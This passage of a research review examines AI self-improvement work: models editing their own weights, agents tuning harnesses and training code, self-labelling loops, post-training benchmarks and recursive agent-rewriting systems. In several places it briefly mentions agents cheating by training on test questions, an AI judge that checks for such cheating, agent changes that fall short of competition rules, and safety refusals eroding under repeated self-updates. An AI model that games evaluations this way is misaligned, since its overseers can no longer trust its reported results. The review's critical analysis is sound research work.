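Most of SEAL's results come from updates that each start from the same weights, but a model that kept learning in use would have to build each update on the last. To test this, Zweiger and colleagues gave the model a stream of passages, trained it on its self-edit for each one, and retested it on all the earlier passages after every update. Accuracy on the earlier passages fell gradually over the eight updates they tried, but did not collapse.

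This is called catastrophic forgetting, and it happens because each update changes weights that earlier knowledge also depends on. The number of passages can't fully explain it, because the model trained on 200 passages together still answered 43.8% of the questions. Each step of that training had to fit a mixture of passages, whereas training on one passage at a time includes nothing to preserve what the model learned from earlier ones.

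SEAL's outer loop doesn't penalize forgetting, since the reward depends only on the newest passage. Zweiger and colleagues suggest reducing the reward when answers about earlier passages get worse, or restricting updates to directions that barely affect existing knowledge. Repeated updates could also weaken abilities that nobody retests, such as refusing dangerous requests.

### Editing the weights directly

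SEAL still uses gradient descent to turn a self-edit into new weights. *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights* (Fan, He and colleagues, 2026) removes that step. In its method, called self-rewriting, a model works in a Python session where it can read and change its own weights, inspect its internal activity, and run the original and edited versions on the same practice problems. The session blocks gradients and optimizers, so every change comes from code the model writes. Self-rewriting, unlike SEAL, does not train the model to make better edits.

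In the main result, one of the edits written by Qwen3.5-27B, an open model with 27 billion weights, raised accuracy on 490 unseen mathematics problems from 57.2% to 63.8%. Both versions answered each problem eight times, and the gain was 6.6 points (95% confidence interval 5.0 to 8.1). Fan and colleagues chose the problems and the statistical test in advance. This is much stronger evidence than a single score from a search log, and the gain is very unlikely to be luck.

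The description of the gain as the product of eight successive improvements is misleading, however. The model had eight separate sessions, and each began with the original weights. In five of them it withdrew its edit or never found one worth keeping. The other three gave these results:

| Session | Change to the weights | Accuracy on unseen problems | Gain over the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Raised one timing setting by 3.0 in seven layers | 57.8% | +0.5 (consistent with chance) |
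| 2 | Altered the last layer along a direction that separates finished from unfinished answers | 61.3% | +4.0 |
| 8 | Raised the same timing setting by 0.5 in all 48 layers that have it | 63.8% | +6.6 |

Fan and colleagues plot the latest submitted version after each session, and the line only goes up. But the edit from session 8 did not build on the one from session 2, and no rule required it to be better. Three unrelated edits of different quality would arrive in order from worst to best one time in six by chance. The researchers leave it to future work to test whether an edited model could edit itself again and gain more.

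The 6.6-point gain comes mostly from the model finishing more answers. The original model ran out of its limit of 16,384 tokens (chunks of text) on 33.6% of its answers. About one in six of those answers ended in a loop of repeated text, sometimes after the model had found the solution. After the session 8 edit, only 26.1% of answers ran out of tokens. This helps anyone using the model with this limit, but it doesn't mean the model reasons better. The edit adds one number to the same setting in every relevant layer, so an ordinary search over a few such numbers would be a useful comparison, but Fan and colleagues compared the edited models only with the original. They also tested these edits only on mathematics, so they would have missed any harm to other abilities.

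Before the model could submit an edit, the surrounding code tested it on 256 practice problems that the model had never seen, which helps separate real gains from overfitting. The model withdrew two edits because they gained only 0.2 points in this check. The check was less good at ranking the rest. The edits from sessions 1 and 8 both gained 2.5 points in the check, but 0.5 and 6.6 in the final test. The check allowed only 4,096 tokens per answer, which probably explains part of the mismatch.

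The claim that smaller models harm themselves is partly right. The 9-billion-weight model submitted an edit that lowered its accuracy from 47.5% to zero. The 4-billion model repeatedly broke itself in its own tests but withdrew the edits at the end, and the 2-billion model made no edit. Each had only one complete session. The 27-billion model also withdrew its edit when it worked under the same limit on answer length. Its successes came in sessions with shorter answers, which made testing much faster. The smaller models had no such sessions, so the evidence that this ability appears only in larger models is weak.

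A second task gives a fairer comparison. In a copy of each model, Fan and colleagues overwrote eight rows of one weight matrix with noise, which reduced accuracy to zero. They then asked the undamaged model to repair the copy. Only the 27-billion-parameter model succeeded, again with one session per size. It correctly identified the damaged matrix, which contained a value 1,397 times the matrix's typical size, and capped the extreme values there and in 19 other matrices. This raised the copy's accuracy to 33.0%, compared with 58.5% for the undamaged model. Capping only the damaged matrix would have given 55.0%, so the unnecessary changes to healthy matrices lowered accuracy by 22 points.

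### Changing the weights or the harness

An agent's failures can come from the harness around the model as well as from the weights, so changing the weights is often not the easiest way to improve the agent. Two systems from 2026 let an agent decide which to change.

In *SIA* (Hebbar, Manawat and colleagues, 2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6 reads records of another model, gpt-oss-120b, working on a task. Claude then either rewrites that model's harness or picks a reinforcement learning method to update its weights. Claude itself stays fixed, so "self-improvement" here refers to the whole system. In the three reported tasks, Claude worked on the harness until progress stalled and then switched to the weights.

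| Task | Start | Best with harness changes | After weight changes too | Previous best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naming the charge in Chinese criminal cases (accuracy) | 13.5% | 50.0% | 70.1% | 45.0% |
| Speeding up a program for graphics chips (score, higher is faster) | 0.105 | 0.120 | 1.475 | 1.292 |
| Cleaning up gene-activity data (score out of 1) | 0.048 | 0.241 | 0.289 | 0.240 |

The weight changes appear to add 20.1 points on the legal task, make a program about 12 times faster, and improve performance on the gene data by a fifth, but each of these results has a problem.

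On the legal task, the model wrote scripts that classify cases, and training rewarded the scripts for their accuracy on the test cases themselves, so the 70.1% is not a held-out score. Some of the gain may carry over to new cases, but we can't tell how much from this experiment. On the gene data, Hebbar and colleagues trace the improvement to two lines of code that round the results to whole numbers and remove negative ones. The first trained version of the model wrote those lines, and anyone can now add them without training a model.

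The graphics-chip result is more convincing, because a faster program is useful in its own right and people can time it. The final program took 1,017 microseconds, compared with 1,161 for the previous best. The harness-only version took 12,483, so it was a very weak baseline. For all three tasks, the weight changes came with extra attempts and compute. One fair test would use the same attempts and compute for more harness changes, and another would change only the weights from the start. Hebbar and colleagues report neither, and they give no results from repeated runs.

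In *RSIFlow* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), GPT-5.6 Sol decides how to improve Qwen3-4B or Qwen3-8B. In each of five rounds, it changes the model's weights, changes the harness, or has the model revise its answers using feedback. One version of the system changes only the weights. Weight changes normally mean fine-tuning the model on its own successful attempts. The system trains on 3,000 tasks in five separate batches, and the researchers test it on 744 tasks from other sources or from separate parts of the same datasets.

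The table gives the gains for Qwen3-4B, in points, when the agent could make only one kind of change.

| Allowed change | Programming | Using software tools | Answering questions by search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | +2.1 | +2.5 | +10.2 |
| Harness | +15.2 | +3.2 | +10.4 |
| Revising answers | +4.1 | +1.0 | +18.1 |
| Any of the three | +19.0 | +3.9 | +18.2 |

Weight changes alone clearly helped only with search. The test set has 342 programming tasks and 202 tool-use tasks, so each score has an error of about three points from the random selection of easier or harder tasks. The gains of 2.1 and 2.5 points are within that error. Revising answers is closer to longer thinking than to training, because the model gets another try at each test task.

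In one run with all three options, the agent chose two harness changes, then two weight changes, then revision. The average scores after the five rounds were 32.2, 38.0, 45.5, 47.1 and 51.2. The two weight changes added 7.4 and 1.7 points, more than weight changes added on average when used alone. One possible reason is that the better harness produced more successful attempts to learn from.

The average score rose from 37.5 for the original model to 51.2 on the same benchmarks, a gain of 13.7 points. Zhang and colleagues describe an improvement of about 19 points, measuring from 32.2. The first harness change appears to have lowered performance on the test tasks by about five points. This is a known risk of RSIFlow's rule, which accepts the first change that raises the score on a training batch.

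The RSIFlow experiments also provide an outside test of SIA on held-out tasks, though the researchers who ran them have a competing method. With Qwen3-4B, SIA averaged 45.2, compared with 41.1 for fine-tuning alone and 43.6 for the better of two methods that change only the harness. Combining fine-tuning with harness changes still helped in this test, but by far less than SIA's original results suggest.

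### When a model labels its own data

SEAL's reward depends on questions and answers that people wrote. In other training loops, the model also produces the answers, so creating data takes almost no human work, but the model's mistakes can feed back into training.

In R-Zero (2025), one copy of a model generates problems and another tries to solve them. *Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision* (2025) calls it the first "ungrounded" method of this type, meaning both the questions and the answers come from the model. Without an outside answer key, such a method has to rely on something like agreement to label answers. The model attempts a problem several times, and its most common answer becomes the label.

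Majority voting makes training labels more accurate on problems the model usually gets right, but less accurate on problems it usually gets wrong. Suppose a problem has one tempting wrong answer and the model makes nine independent attempts. If each attempt is right 90% of the time, the majority is right 99.9% of the time. At 60%, the majority is right 73% of the time. At 40%, it is right only 27% of the time, so training will usually reinforce the mistake and make the next vote worse.

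The loop also tends to move towards the second kind of problem. *Dr. Zero* (2026) describes how easy questions earn the question-writer less reward as the solver improves, which pushes the question-writer towards harder ones. Harder questions are useful for learning, but majority labels are least reliable on them. Label quality can therefore fall from round to round even while the model improves. We can't detect this by measuring how often the model agrees with itself, because training on majority answers makes it more consistent whether those answers are right or wrong.

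Some self-training loops improve over several rounds without decaying. *Easy Samples Are All You Need* (2026) describes a loop that starts with a small share of correctly labelled problems. Over three rounds, the labels it made for other problems became steadily more accurate, even as it selected harder ones. *MM-Zero* (2026) describes a loop that trains models that handle images without using outside data. A model with 8 billion weights improved from 50.7% to 54.1% on visual mathematics after three rounds, and average performance was still rising after five. These results are encouraging, but errors could build up so slowly that they take more than five rounds to appear.

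A more dependable remedy is to bring in information that the model did not produce. Dr. Zero's agents use an external search system. Absolute Zero uses only programming tasks, where running the code shows whether an answer is right. SPICE draws its questions and answers from a large collection of documents. *Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision* introduces R-Few, which keeps R-Zero's loop but shows the question-writer a few human examples and mixes human problems into the training. R-Few also filters out problems that are too easy or too hard for the solver, but the solver's estimate of its success rate can be wrong for the same reason as its labels.

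## Can AI agents improve training code better than ordinary search?

Programs that search for good training settings are much older than coding agents. A person lists the settings that may change, such as the learning rate and the number of layers, and the program tries different combinations. A coding agent can read the training code and rewrite any part of it, including the optimizer and the network. That freedom is useful only if the agent finds better changes than a search program would with the same computing time, and most tests of these agents don't make that comparison.

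### The autoresearch loop

The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy wrote autoresearch, a small program that lets a language model experiment with training code on its own. Each round works like this:

1. The agent reads the best version of the training file so far, along with a list of earlier attempts and their scores.
2. It writes a new version. It can change anything in this file, but the file that prepares the data is read-only.
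3. The new version trains a language model with about 50 million weights from scratch, for exactly five minutes on one GPU.
4. If the loss on unseen text is lower than before, the new version becomes the incumbent. Otherwise the loop discards it.

The fixed time limit allows very different designs to be compared, since a larger network completes fewer training steps in the same time. But it also favors edits that help in short runs, a problem known as short-horizon bias, and keeping every edit that scores higher means keeping some that did so by chance.

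In Karpathy's demonstration, the agent lowered the model's score from about 0.991 to about 0.978 bits per byte in fewer than 100 trials. That is a real improvement for such a small model, but the demonstration doesn't show whether an ordinary search program would have done worse.

### A direct comparison with classical search

*Can LLMs Beat Classical Hyperparameter Optimization Algorithms?* (Ferreira, Wobbe and colleagues, 2026) compares nine methods on the autoresearch task. Each had 24 hours of GPU time, enough for about 300 trials or more, and the researchers repeated each search with three seeds. Eight methods could change only 14 settings, which the researchers extracted automatically from the training file. In the ninth, a language model could edit the code freely, as in Karpathy's loop.

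The best classical method was TPE (the tree-structured Parzen estimator). It divides past trials into a good group and the rest, estimates how common each value of a setting is in each group, and tries values much more common in the good group. Another classical method, CMA-ES, draws candidate settings from a normal distribution, then shifts and reshapes the distribution towards the candidates that scored well.

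Ferreira and colleagues also built a hybrid of CMA-ES and a language model. CMA-ES proposes a candidate on every trial. On about 30% of trials, the language model receives that proposal, the position and shape of the distribution CMA-ES samples from, and the best and most recent results, and it can replace the proposal with its own. CMA-ES then updates its distribution using the result, whichever proposal was tested.

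The table gives the average best score for most of the methods, in bits per byte (lower is better). The spread is the standard deviation across the three seeds.

| Method | Best score | Spread | Trials that ran out of memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hybrid with Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.9739 | 0.0012 | 17% |
| Hybrid with Qwen3.5-27B | 0.9763 | 0.0005 | 15% |
| TPE | 0.9768 | 0.0019 | 11% |
| Free code editing by Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.9770 | 0.0027 | 5% |
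| CMA-ES | 0.9785 | 0.0036 | 16% |
| Free code editing by Qwen3.5-27B | 0.9814 | 0.0046 | 12% |
| Free code editing by Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.9826 | 0.0004 | 3% |
| Random search | 0.9873 | 0.0021 | 56% |
| Qwen3.5-27B choosing the 14 settings | 0.9904 | 0.0002 | 1% |

TPE and free editing by Opus 4.6 are practically tied, with a gap of 0.0002, about a tenth of the smaller of their two spreads. The hybrid with Opus 4.6 leads TPE by 0.0029 and free editing by 0.0031, and each gap is larger than the spread of either method being compared. But with only three seeds, a gap as large as 0.0029 would appear about one time in ten even if the hybrid and TPE were equally good.

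The 24 hours cover only training, not the time the language models took to write their proposals, which favors the language models. But these models are from early 2026, and newer ones have since replaced them. Free editing worked much better with Opus 4.6 than with Qwen3.5-27B, so a current model might well beat TPE on this task.

Language models did badly when they could only choose values for the 14 settings. Qwen3.5-27B made tiny changes and finished close to where it started. Two other methods that used the same model tried a much wider range of settings, but 48% and 61% of their trials ran out of memory. Random search, which doesn't use earlier results, failed about as often, so the model seems to have learned little from earlier failures. TPE and CMA-ES keep a numerical summary of which settings work, which steered them away from most settings that crash.

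It is less clear why the hybrid did well. In one example, CMA-ES proposed batch sizes of 61 and 133,143, and the language model changed them to 64 and 131,072, powers of two that suit the hardware better. It also switched the network to a form of attention that needs less memory. CMA-ES does not start with this information. But in the one search that Ferreira and colleagues examined in detail, the language model made 32% of the proposals and produced only 25% of the new best scores, so its proposals were slightly less likely to set a new best than those of CMA-ES. They could still have helped indirectly by moving CMA-ES's search to a better region.

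The result also depends on what share of the proposals the language model makes. With a Qwen model of 0.8 billion weights making 10% of the proposals, the hybrid scored 0.9744 over two seeds, almost the same as with Opus 4.6 making 30%. When the 27-billion-weight model made 80% of the proposals, the score was 0.9902, much worse than CMA-ES alone. A useful control would have TPE make 30% of the proposals instead of a language model. If that worked just as well, the benefit would come from mixing two search methods rather than from any information about training that the language model contributes.

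Free editing should have its biggest advantage when the best changes aren't among the settings a search can adjust. For example, the agent in *Large Discovery Models* got its largest gain from a memory component, which a search over these 14 settings could not have found. But that run did not include a classical search for comparison.

### Can agents design better training algorithms?

A better training algorithm can help every later run that uses it, while good settings help with one training program. *AI4AI-Bench* (Chi, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests whether agents can develop better algorithms. The benchmark has ten research projects, each with working code for a different type of training. One fine-tunes a model to write programs, another teaches a model to solve Sokoban puzzles by reinforcement learning, and a third removes 70% of a language model's weights with the aim of keeping its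 predictions accurate.

The agent has four hours on one GPU to rewrite the code, and can run a quick test of its ideas any number of times. It then submits only the source code. The benchmark runs this code from scratch for up to 12 hours, and an evaluator that the agent could not see or change scores the resulting model. The original code gets the same 12 hours and evaluator, so extra compute can't explain a win. For some tasks, the quick test uses part of the final test data, so some overfitting is possible.

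The ten tasks use different measures, so Chi and colleagues convert each result to a common scale. A model that has learned nothing scores 0, the original code scores 0.1, and a perfect result scores 1. Above 0.1, the score is

0.1 + 0.9 × (improvement over the original) / (largest possible improvement)

For example, the original code for removing weights gives a perplexity of 53.4, and a perfect model would have a perplexity of 1. The scale uses the logarithm of perplexity, so the largest possible improvement is ln 53.4 = 3.98. A submission that lowers perplexity to 16.2 reduces the logarithm by 3.98 − 2.79 = 1.19, which is 30% of the largest possible improvement, and scores 0.37.

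A perplexity of 1 means predicting every word of the test text with certainty, which no model can do. The small models in these tasks also can't reach some of the other perfect scores. So a low score doesn't mean that an expert would have done much better, and Chi and colleagues didn't test any human experts.

Six AI systems were tested at different levels of reasoning effort, making 29 configurations, and each configuration attempted each task once. The average score was 0.166. Claude Opus 5 had the highest average, at 0.250, followed by GPT-5.6 Sol at 0.191. Of the 290 attempts, 124 either did worse than the original code or produced no usable model.

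Much of the improvement comes from two tasks. Eight configurations scored above 0.87 on Sokoban, and most did well at removing weights. The average across the other eight tasks was only about 0.12. On fine-tuning for programming, the best of the 29 attempts raised the success rate from 12.7% to 13.8%, a gain that could be due to chance.

The Sokoban result also shows how hard it is to define a better algorithm. The agents with perfect scores replaced reinforcement learning with imitation. They generated puzzles, used a solver to find the best move at each step, and trained the model to copy those moves. This approach works only where a program can already find the right moves, so it isn't a better method of reinforcement learning in general.

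Most submissions did not change the learning method. Chi and colleagues had a language model read the code changes and sort them into two kinds. Some changes affect how a run goes, such as its length, its learning rate, or which saved model to keep. Others affect how the model learns, through the loss, the update rule, the data, or the source of the correct answers. Of the 263 submissions the language model could classify, 122 included a change to how the model learns. Those 122 scored 0.226 on average, compared with 0.126 for the rest.

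That gap of 0.100 has a standard error of 0.022, so it is unlikely to be chance, but changing the learning method may not have caused the higher scores. Stronger systems made such changes more often and might have scored higher anyway. Sokoban also accounts for almost half of the gap, since the averages without it are 0.182 and 0.128. The weight-removal task could have a similar effect, because its original code does no training and an agent can gain a lot by adding some.

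More reasoning effort clearly helped on average. From the lowest setting to the highest, the share of submissions that changed the learning method rose from 8% to 64%, and the average score rose from 0.094 to 0.196. Only the GPT-5.6 models offered the lowest setting, but their average rose by a similar amount, from 0.094 to 0.204. Part of the rise in score came from avoiding complete failures, since 12 of the 19 zero scores were at the two lowest settings. More effort didn't help every system. Opus 5 did best at medium effort, scoring 0.288, and fell to 0.225 at maximum effort, mainly because its Sokoban score dropped from 1.000 to 0.169. Each configuration had only one attempt per task, so a single bad run can change its average that much.

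The benchmark does not compare the agents with a classical search method such as TPE. More than half of the submissions changed only things that a search program could also change, and TPE might have matched them in the same four hours. Adding TPE as a baseline would show how much of the agents' score depends on being able to rewrite code.

### Training a model from start to finish

Developers first train a language model to predict text, which produces a base model. They then use further training, called post-training, to make it follow instructions and solve problems. *PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) tests how well AI agents can do post-training. An agent gets a small base model, one target benchmark, internet access, and ten hours on one GPU. It has to find the data, write the training code and hand over a trained model. The test covers 28 combinations of four base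 models and seven benchmarks. An AI judge checks for cheating, such as training on the test questions, and any flagged run gets the base model's score.

The overall score is a weighted average that gives more weight to benchmarks on which the developers' official post-trained models improved least over the base models. In March 2026, the best agent, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 23.2%, compared with 7.5% for the base models and 51.1% for the official post-trained models.

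Comparing the agents' results with the base models' 7.5% makes the agents look better than they were. Base models often know an answer but give it in the wrong format. Putting a few examples in the prompt can fix this without training, and doing so raised the base models' score to 18.1%. Opus 4.6's remaining lead of about five points comes entirely from function calling, in which a model writes a correctly formatted request to a piece of software. On school mathematics and programming, the models it trained did worse than the base models given examples.

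Later agents are much better. *TrainExplorer* (November 2026) includes newer results and introduces its own system, which first picks training strategies from a library of more than 300 papers. The system then changes one part of the training process at a time to isolate the effect of each change.

| Benchmark | Base models with examples in the prompt | Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.6 Sol | TrainExplorer | Official models |
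|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics | 5.1 | 5.0 | 7.5 | 11.4 | 29.2 |
| Creative writing | 7.2 | 7.8 | 26.4 | 34.7 | 70.2 |
| Function calling | 1.7 | 75.9 | 94.4 | 92.0 | 85.0 |
| Graduate-level science | 22.6 | 25.5 | 30.1 | 31.8 | 36.2 |
| School mathematics | 45.0 | 41.0 | 69.5 | 78.5 | 87.0 |
| Health advice | 19.1 | 18.8 | 27.4 | 30.9 | 43.3 |
| Programming | 31.5 | 24.7 | 64.0 | 59.0 | 71.5 |
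| Weighted average | 18.1 | 23.2 | 36.2 | 39.0 | 51.1 |

GPT-5.6 Sol and TrainExplorer beat the untrained models that were given examples on every benchmark, so format can't explain the improvement. Both also beat the official models at function calling. But an agent works on one benchmark at a time, while the official models have to be good at many things. A model an agent trained for ten hours on function calling could be worse at everything else.

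TrainExplorer runs on GLM-5.2, an open-weight model. The same model in Claude Code, a general coding harness, scored 31.7, so the new harness added 7.3 points. A test on the smallest base model suggests that the library of papers mattered more than the one-change-at-a-time rule. The full system scored 37.8 in that test, compared with 34.2 without the rule and 32.5 without the step that uses the library. The score without the library step was about the same as Claude Code's 33.0.

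These averages are comparable only when they cover the same base models, because some base models are much easier to improve than others.

| Base model | GPT-5.6 Sol | TrainExplorer | Official model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 34.9 | 37.8 | 49.4 |
| Qwen3-4B | 41.2 | 49.5 | 63.8 |
| SmolLM3-3B | 36.5 | 35.7 | 44.8 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 32.4 | 33.1 | 46.6 |

TrainExplorer scored 49.5 on Qwen3-4B, compared with 63.8 for the official Qwen3-4B. If a paper tested only this model, comparing its score with the official models' overall average of 51.1 would make the gap look too small. Qwen3-4B also accounts for about three-quarters of TrainExplorer's average lead over GPT-5.6 Sol. On SmolLM3-3B, GPT-5.6 Sol was slightly ahead.

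Some of the scores from these searches are too high. On the competition mathematics benchmark, which has only 30 questions, TrainExplorer's best score in one search rose to 33.3%. When the researchers evaluated the final models three times each, the highest average for any base model was 26.7%. Selection bias on so few questions would produce a drop like this. The final averages in the tables are less biased, though the system still chose its models using the benchmark's own questions.

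PostTrainBench doesn't compare agents with ordinary search either. Rank and colleagues found that every agent relied mainly on supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model on examples of good answers. The agents spent most of their effort on data and settings. A simple baseline would be a search program that uses a standard fine-tuning script and popular public datasets, and chooses the data mixture and learning rate within the same ten hours.

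### Who sets the NanoGPT speed records?

AI4AI-Bench uses research projects' code as it was released, which may leave easy improvements for an agent to find. The NanoGPT speedrun is a harder test because people have been competing on it since May 2024. The goal is to train a small language model to a fixed loss as quickly as possible on eight GPUs. By March 2026, 36 contributors had set 77 records and cut the time from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes. Some of their ideas spread well beyond the competition, including Muon, the optimizer that learned optimizers have struggled to beat.

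In April, METR (2026), an organization that measures what AI systems can do, published an analysis of all 77 records. The official history lists AI agents as contributors to four of them, all since late 2025. The agents sped up communication between GPUs, combined several steps of the loss calculation, improved memory access, and changed the learning rate and the length of the training texts. One also noticed that the compiled code had been ignoring a setting for months.

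METR classified each record by how original the idea was, with help from Claude Code. None of the four agent records fell into the top two categories, "deep" and "breakthrough", and all used or adapted existing ideas. But the same is true of many recent human records, so four cases can't show that agents are less original. Less original ideas can also produce large gains, since records in the two lower categories account for about 21-fold of the 31-fold speed-up.

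We can't tell from the list of records how efficient the agents were. Each of the four agent records also credits a person, and nobody has published how much that person guided the agent, how many attempts failed, or how much compute the work took. The list also leaves out failed human attempts.

In July, METR (2026) filled some of this gap by running agents itself. It started six long runs from record 78, which took about 86 seconds to train, and retested the final programs. The programs from GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 were no faster than the starting point when retested, although both models had appeared to make steady progress. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 made real improvements, but METR judged that only about 70% of their changes would meet the competition's standards.

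METR compared those improvements with what people achieve for the same money. Based on interviews with two leading contributors, it estimated that a 1% speed-up takes a person about 16 hours, or roughly $2,500 of work. It then estimated the break-even budget, above which a person would achieve a larger speed-up than an agent. After runs costing more than $10,000 in total, estimates of this budget ranged from zero to about $3,000, which corresponds to a speed-up of a little over 1%.

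The human cost is very uncertain, and METR thinks its set-up wasted money on unnecessary experiments, which made up 70% to 90% of the cost of most runs. Even so, the agents seem to have found a few cheap improvements and then mostly stopped finding more. The runs tested agents working alone, so they don't show how much an agent could speed up a person who uses it well.

### Agents trained to train models

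The agents discussed so far are general-purpose models that learned about machine learning mostly from text and coding practice. Two projects from 2026 train a language model specifically to run training experiments. This is the closest language models come to a learned optimizer, because an outer loop changes the weights of the model that decides how other models train.

In *Training LLM Agents to Automate LLM Post-Training with RSI-Dojo*, Gao, Yu and colleagues (2026) turned recent research papers and existing evaluations into 281 practice tasks. In each task, an agent has to post-train a model to do better on a particular dataset. The researchers had stronger models attempt the tasks and discarded attempts that involved cheating or bad habits, or that did not improve the model. They trained two smaller Qwen models to imitate the remaining 324 attempts.

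On PostTrainBench, the model with 9 billion weights improved from 7.7 to 16.5, and the one with 35 billion from 13.1 to 30.0. In the same set-up, GPT-5.5 scored 27.8, GLM-5.2 scored 29.5 and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash scored 36.4. These scores differ somewhat from those in other papers because the harness strongly affects the results. GPT-5.4, for example, scored 26.2 here but 19.0 in the TrainExplorer comparison.

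Much of what the 35-billion-weight model learned was how to get a run to work. Before the extra training, it completed at least one successful training run in 15 of the 28 combinations and improved the base model in 11. Afterwards, it completed one in all 28 and improved the base model in 26. Many of the early gains within a run came from practical details, such as ensuring that the trained model stops writing at the right point. The agent also got better at choosing experiments, with the share that improved on its previous best rising from 25% to 35%.

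The skill carries over unevenly. The larger model did well on school mathematics, science questions and health advice, which resemble many of the practice tasks, but was weaker on competition mathematics and creative writing. Gao and colleagues explain that attempts at hard mathematics rarely succeeded, so their filter removed most of them. For creative writing, the best strategy is often to learn from a larger model's answers, and none of the practice sessions showed this. The results are therefore evidence that the skill transfers to new benchmarks similar to the practice tasks, but not that it extends to strategies missing from the training data.

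*AutoLLMResearch* (Guo, Chawla and colleagues, 2026) looked at transfer from experiments that need little compute to ones that need a lot. A search program can run 300 five-minute trials, but running 300 trials that each take hundreds of GPU-hours is impractical. People get around this by experimenting on small models and working out how the best settings change with size. Guo and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B, a model with 4 billion weights, to do the same. It had to choose network designs, learning rates and batch sizes, reinforcement learning settings, and training data mixtures.

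The agent proposes a configuration and looks up the result in a table of completed experiments, which took more than a million GPU-hours to produce, instead of running the experiment itself. During its own training, it sees results from the smallest experiments and gets up to five tries at configuring a medium-sized one. It learns first by imitating successful attempts, then by reinforcement learning with a reward that counts every try, so one lucky guess isn't enough. In the test, it sees results from medium-sized experiments and must configure the largest ones, which weren't used in its training.

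Guo and colleagues measure regret, which is 0 if the agent finds the best configuration and 1 if it finds only the worst. The table shows average regret across the four task types.

| Version of Qwen3-4B | Average regret |
|---|---|
| Before training | 0.247 |
| After imitation only | 0.144 |
| After reinforcement learning only | 0.190 |
| After both | 0.035 |

The fully trained agent also did better than random search, several older methods that learn from past experiments, and much larger models, such as GPT-5, without special training. This is good evidence that a small model can learn to use experiments that need little compute to choose settings for those that need much more. In one of the harder tests, the available network sizes differed from those in training, so the agent could not repeat a configuration that had worked before.

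The agent's written reasoning is a less reliable guide to what it learned. In one example, the best learning rate had been 0.00195 for a model with 268 million weights and 0.00069 for one with 429 million. For a model with 536 million weights and ten times as much training text, the agent said the rate should lie between those two values and chose 0.00195, which worked better than the untrained agent's choice of 0.0055. But by the agent's own rule that larger models need lower rates, the rate should have been below 0.00069 unless the extra text justified a higher one.

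Every type of task in the test also appeared in training at a smaller scale, so the experiment shows transfer only to larger versions of familiar problems. Testing whether the agent learned anything more general would require a fifth type of task. The comparison also leaves out the method many researchers would use here, which is to fit a simple curve to the best settings from the small experiments and extend it to the large one.

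## Does an improved system get better at improving itself?

An agent that can improve training code could also work on its own code. If each change made it better at finding the next one, the gains would compound. Experiments with agents that modify themselves can support three different claims, each of which needs its own test.

| Claim | Test |
|---|---|
| The loop keeps finding real improvements | Score the accepted versions again with fresh runs |
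| The improvements carry over to other work | Score them on held-out tasks |
| The improved system is a better improver | Let the old and new versions each run the loop from the same starting point, and compare the results |

Even a system that passes all three tests may slow down, because the easiest improvements usually come first. If each round gains 80% as much as the one before, the total gain can never exceed five times the first round's. Progress compounds only if the system's ability to improve itself grows faster than the remaining improvements get harder to find.

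### AIDE², an agent that rewrites research agents

In *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents*, Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues (2026) describe a system called AIDE² and test all three claims. They work at Weco AI, which sells research agents of this kind and so benefits from a good result.

AIDE² changes an agent's harness but not the weights of its language model. In the inner loop, a research agent receives some code and a score to improve. It writes new versions until it has spent a fixed amount of money on the language model and on running the code. It then submits one version, which the system scores on hidden data. The agent's grade is its average hidden score over a set of tasks: training models, solving programming-contest problems, and improving the harnesses of other agents.

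In the outer loop, another agent reads earlier research agents' code and grades, then rewrites the best agent so far. If the new version gets a higher grade, it replaces the old one.

In the main run, the agent that did the rewriting never changed. It was Weco's own product, which the company's engineers had developed over two years. This agent edited each accepted version in turn, and none of those versions took over the editing. The main run can therefore support the first two claims but not the third.

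The run lasted eight days and covered a simple starting agent and 99 rewrites. The loop accepted seven rewrites, and the incumbent's grade rose from 0.703 to 0.778. The human-built agent scored 0.749 on the same tasks. The loop accepted two rewrites in one repeat run and four in the other.

The number of accepted rewrites is weak evidence of steady improvement. In a series of random scores with no upward trend, the second score has a 1 in 2 chance of being the highest so far, the third has a 1 in 3 chance, and so on. Adding these chances up to the hundredth score gives an average of 4.2 new records. The three runs averaged 4.3 accepted rewrites. The main run looked better than a trendless series, because four of its seven acceptances came after step 30, when such a series would average only about 1.2 new records. But it had the most acceptances of the three runs, so it may not be typical.

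The final grade also contains some selection bias. Srikanth and colleagues ran each task several times to reduce the noise. But if the remaining noise in a grade had a standard deviation of 0.03, the best of a hundred useless edits would appear to raise the grade by about as much as this loop did.

### Do the gains carry over?

The held-out tests are much better evidence. Srikanth and colleagues tested the incumbents from steps 47 and 85 on four benchmarks that the run had not used.

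| Benchmark | Type of problem | Tasks | Runs per task | Better of the two improved agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALE-Bench | Programming-contest optimization | 10 | 10 | Step 85 |
| MLE-Bench | Machine learning competitions | 22 | 3 | Step 47 |
| FML-Bench | Machine learning research code | 18 | 3 | Step 85 |
| WeatherBench 2 | Weather forecasting with a physics model | 1 | 3 | Step 47 |

Both improved agents beat the starting agent on all four benchmarks, and the agent from step 85 matched or beat the human-built one on each. This supports the claim that the gains transfer. But the loop accepted two more rewrites after step 47, which raised the grade but improved results on only two of the four benchmarks. The later part of the run may have improved the grade more than the agent's general ability.

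The weather result is the most surprising, because none of the selection tasks resembled weather forecasting. In every run, both improved agents found the same kind of change to the forecasting model's numerical methods. The starting agent and the human-built agent each found a comparable solution in at most one run out of three. But one task doesn't show how often the advantage would appear on other unfamiliar problems.

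Some of the gain probably came from cheaper prompts. The starting agent put the full history of its earlier attempts into each prompt, so its prompts kept growing. The final agent used a short summary instead. On a typical task, this made the prompts 7 times shorter on MLE-Bench and about 50 times shorter on ALE-Bench and FML-Bench, which leaves money for more attempts when the budget is the limit. The efficiency gain is real, but the loop can't repeat it because a prompt that is already 50 times shorter has little left to cut.

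The final agent also searches differently. The starting agent always extended its highest-scoring program, so nearly all its attempts could descend from one early idea. The final agent maintains five styles of solution, such as cautious edits and complete rewrites. Every five steps, it continues its best program in a different style.

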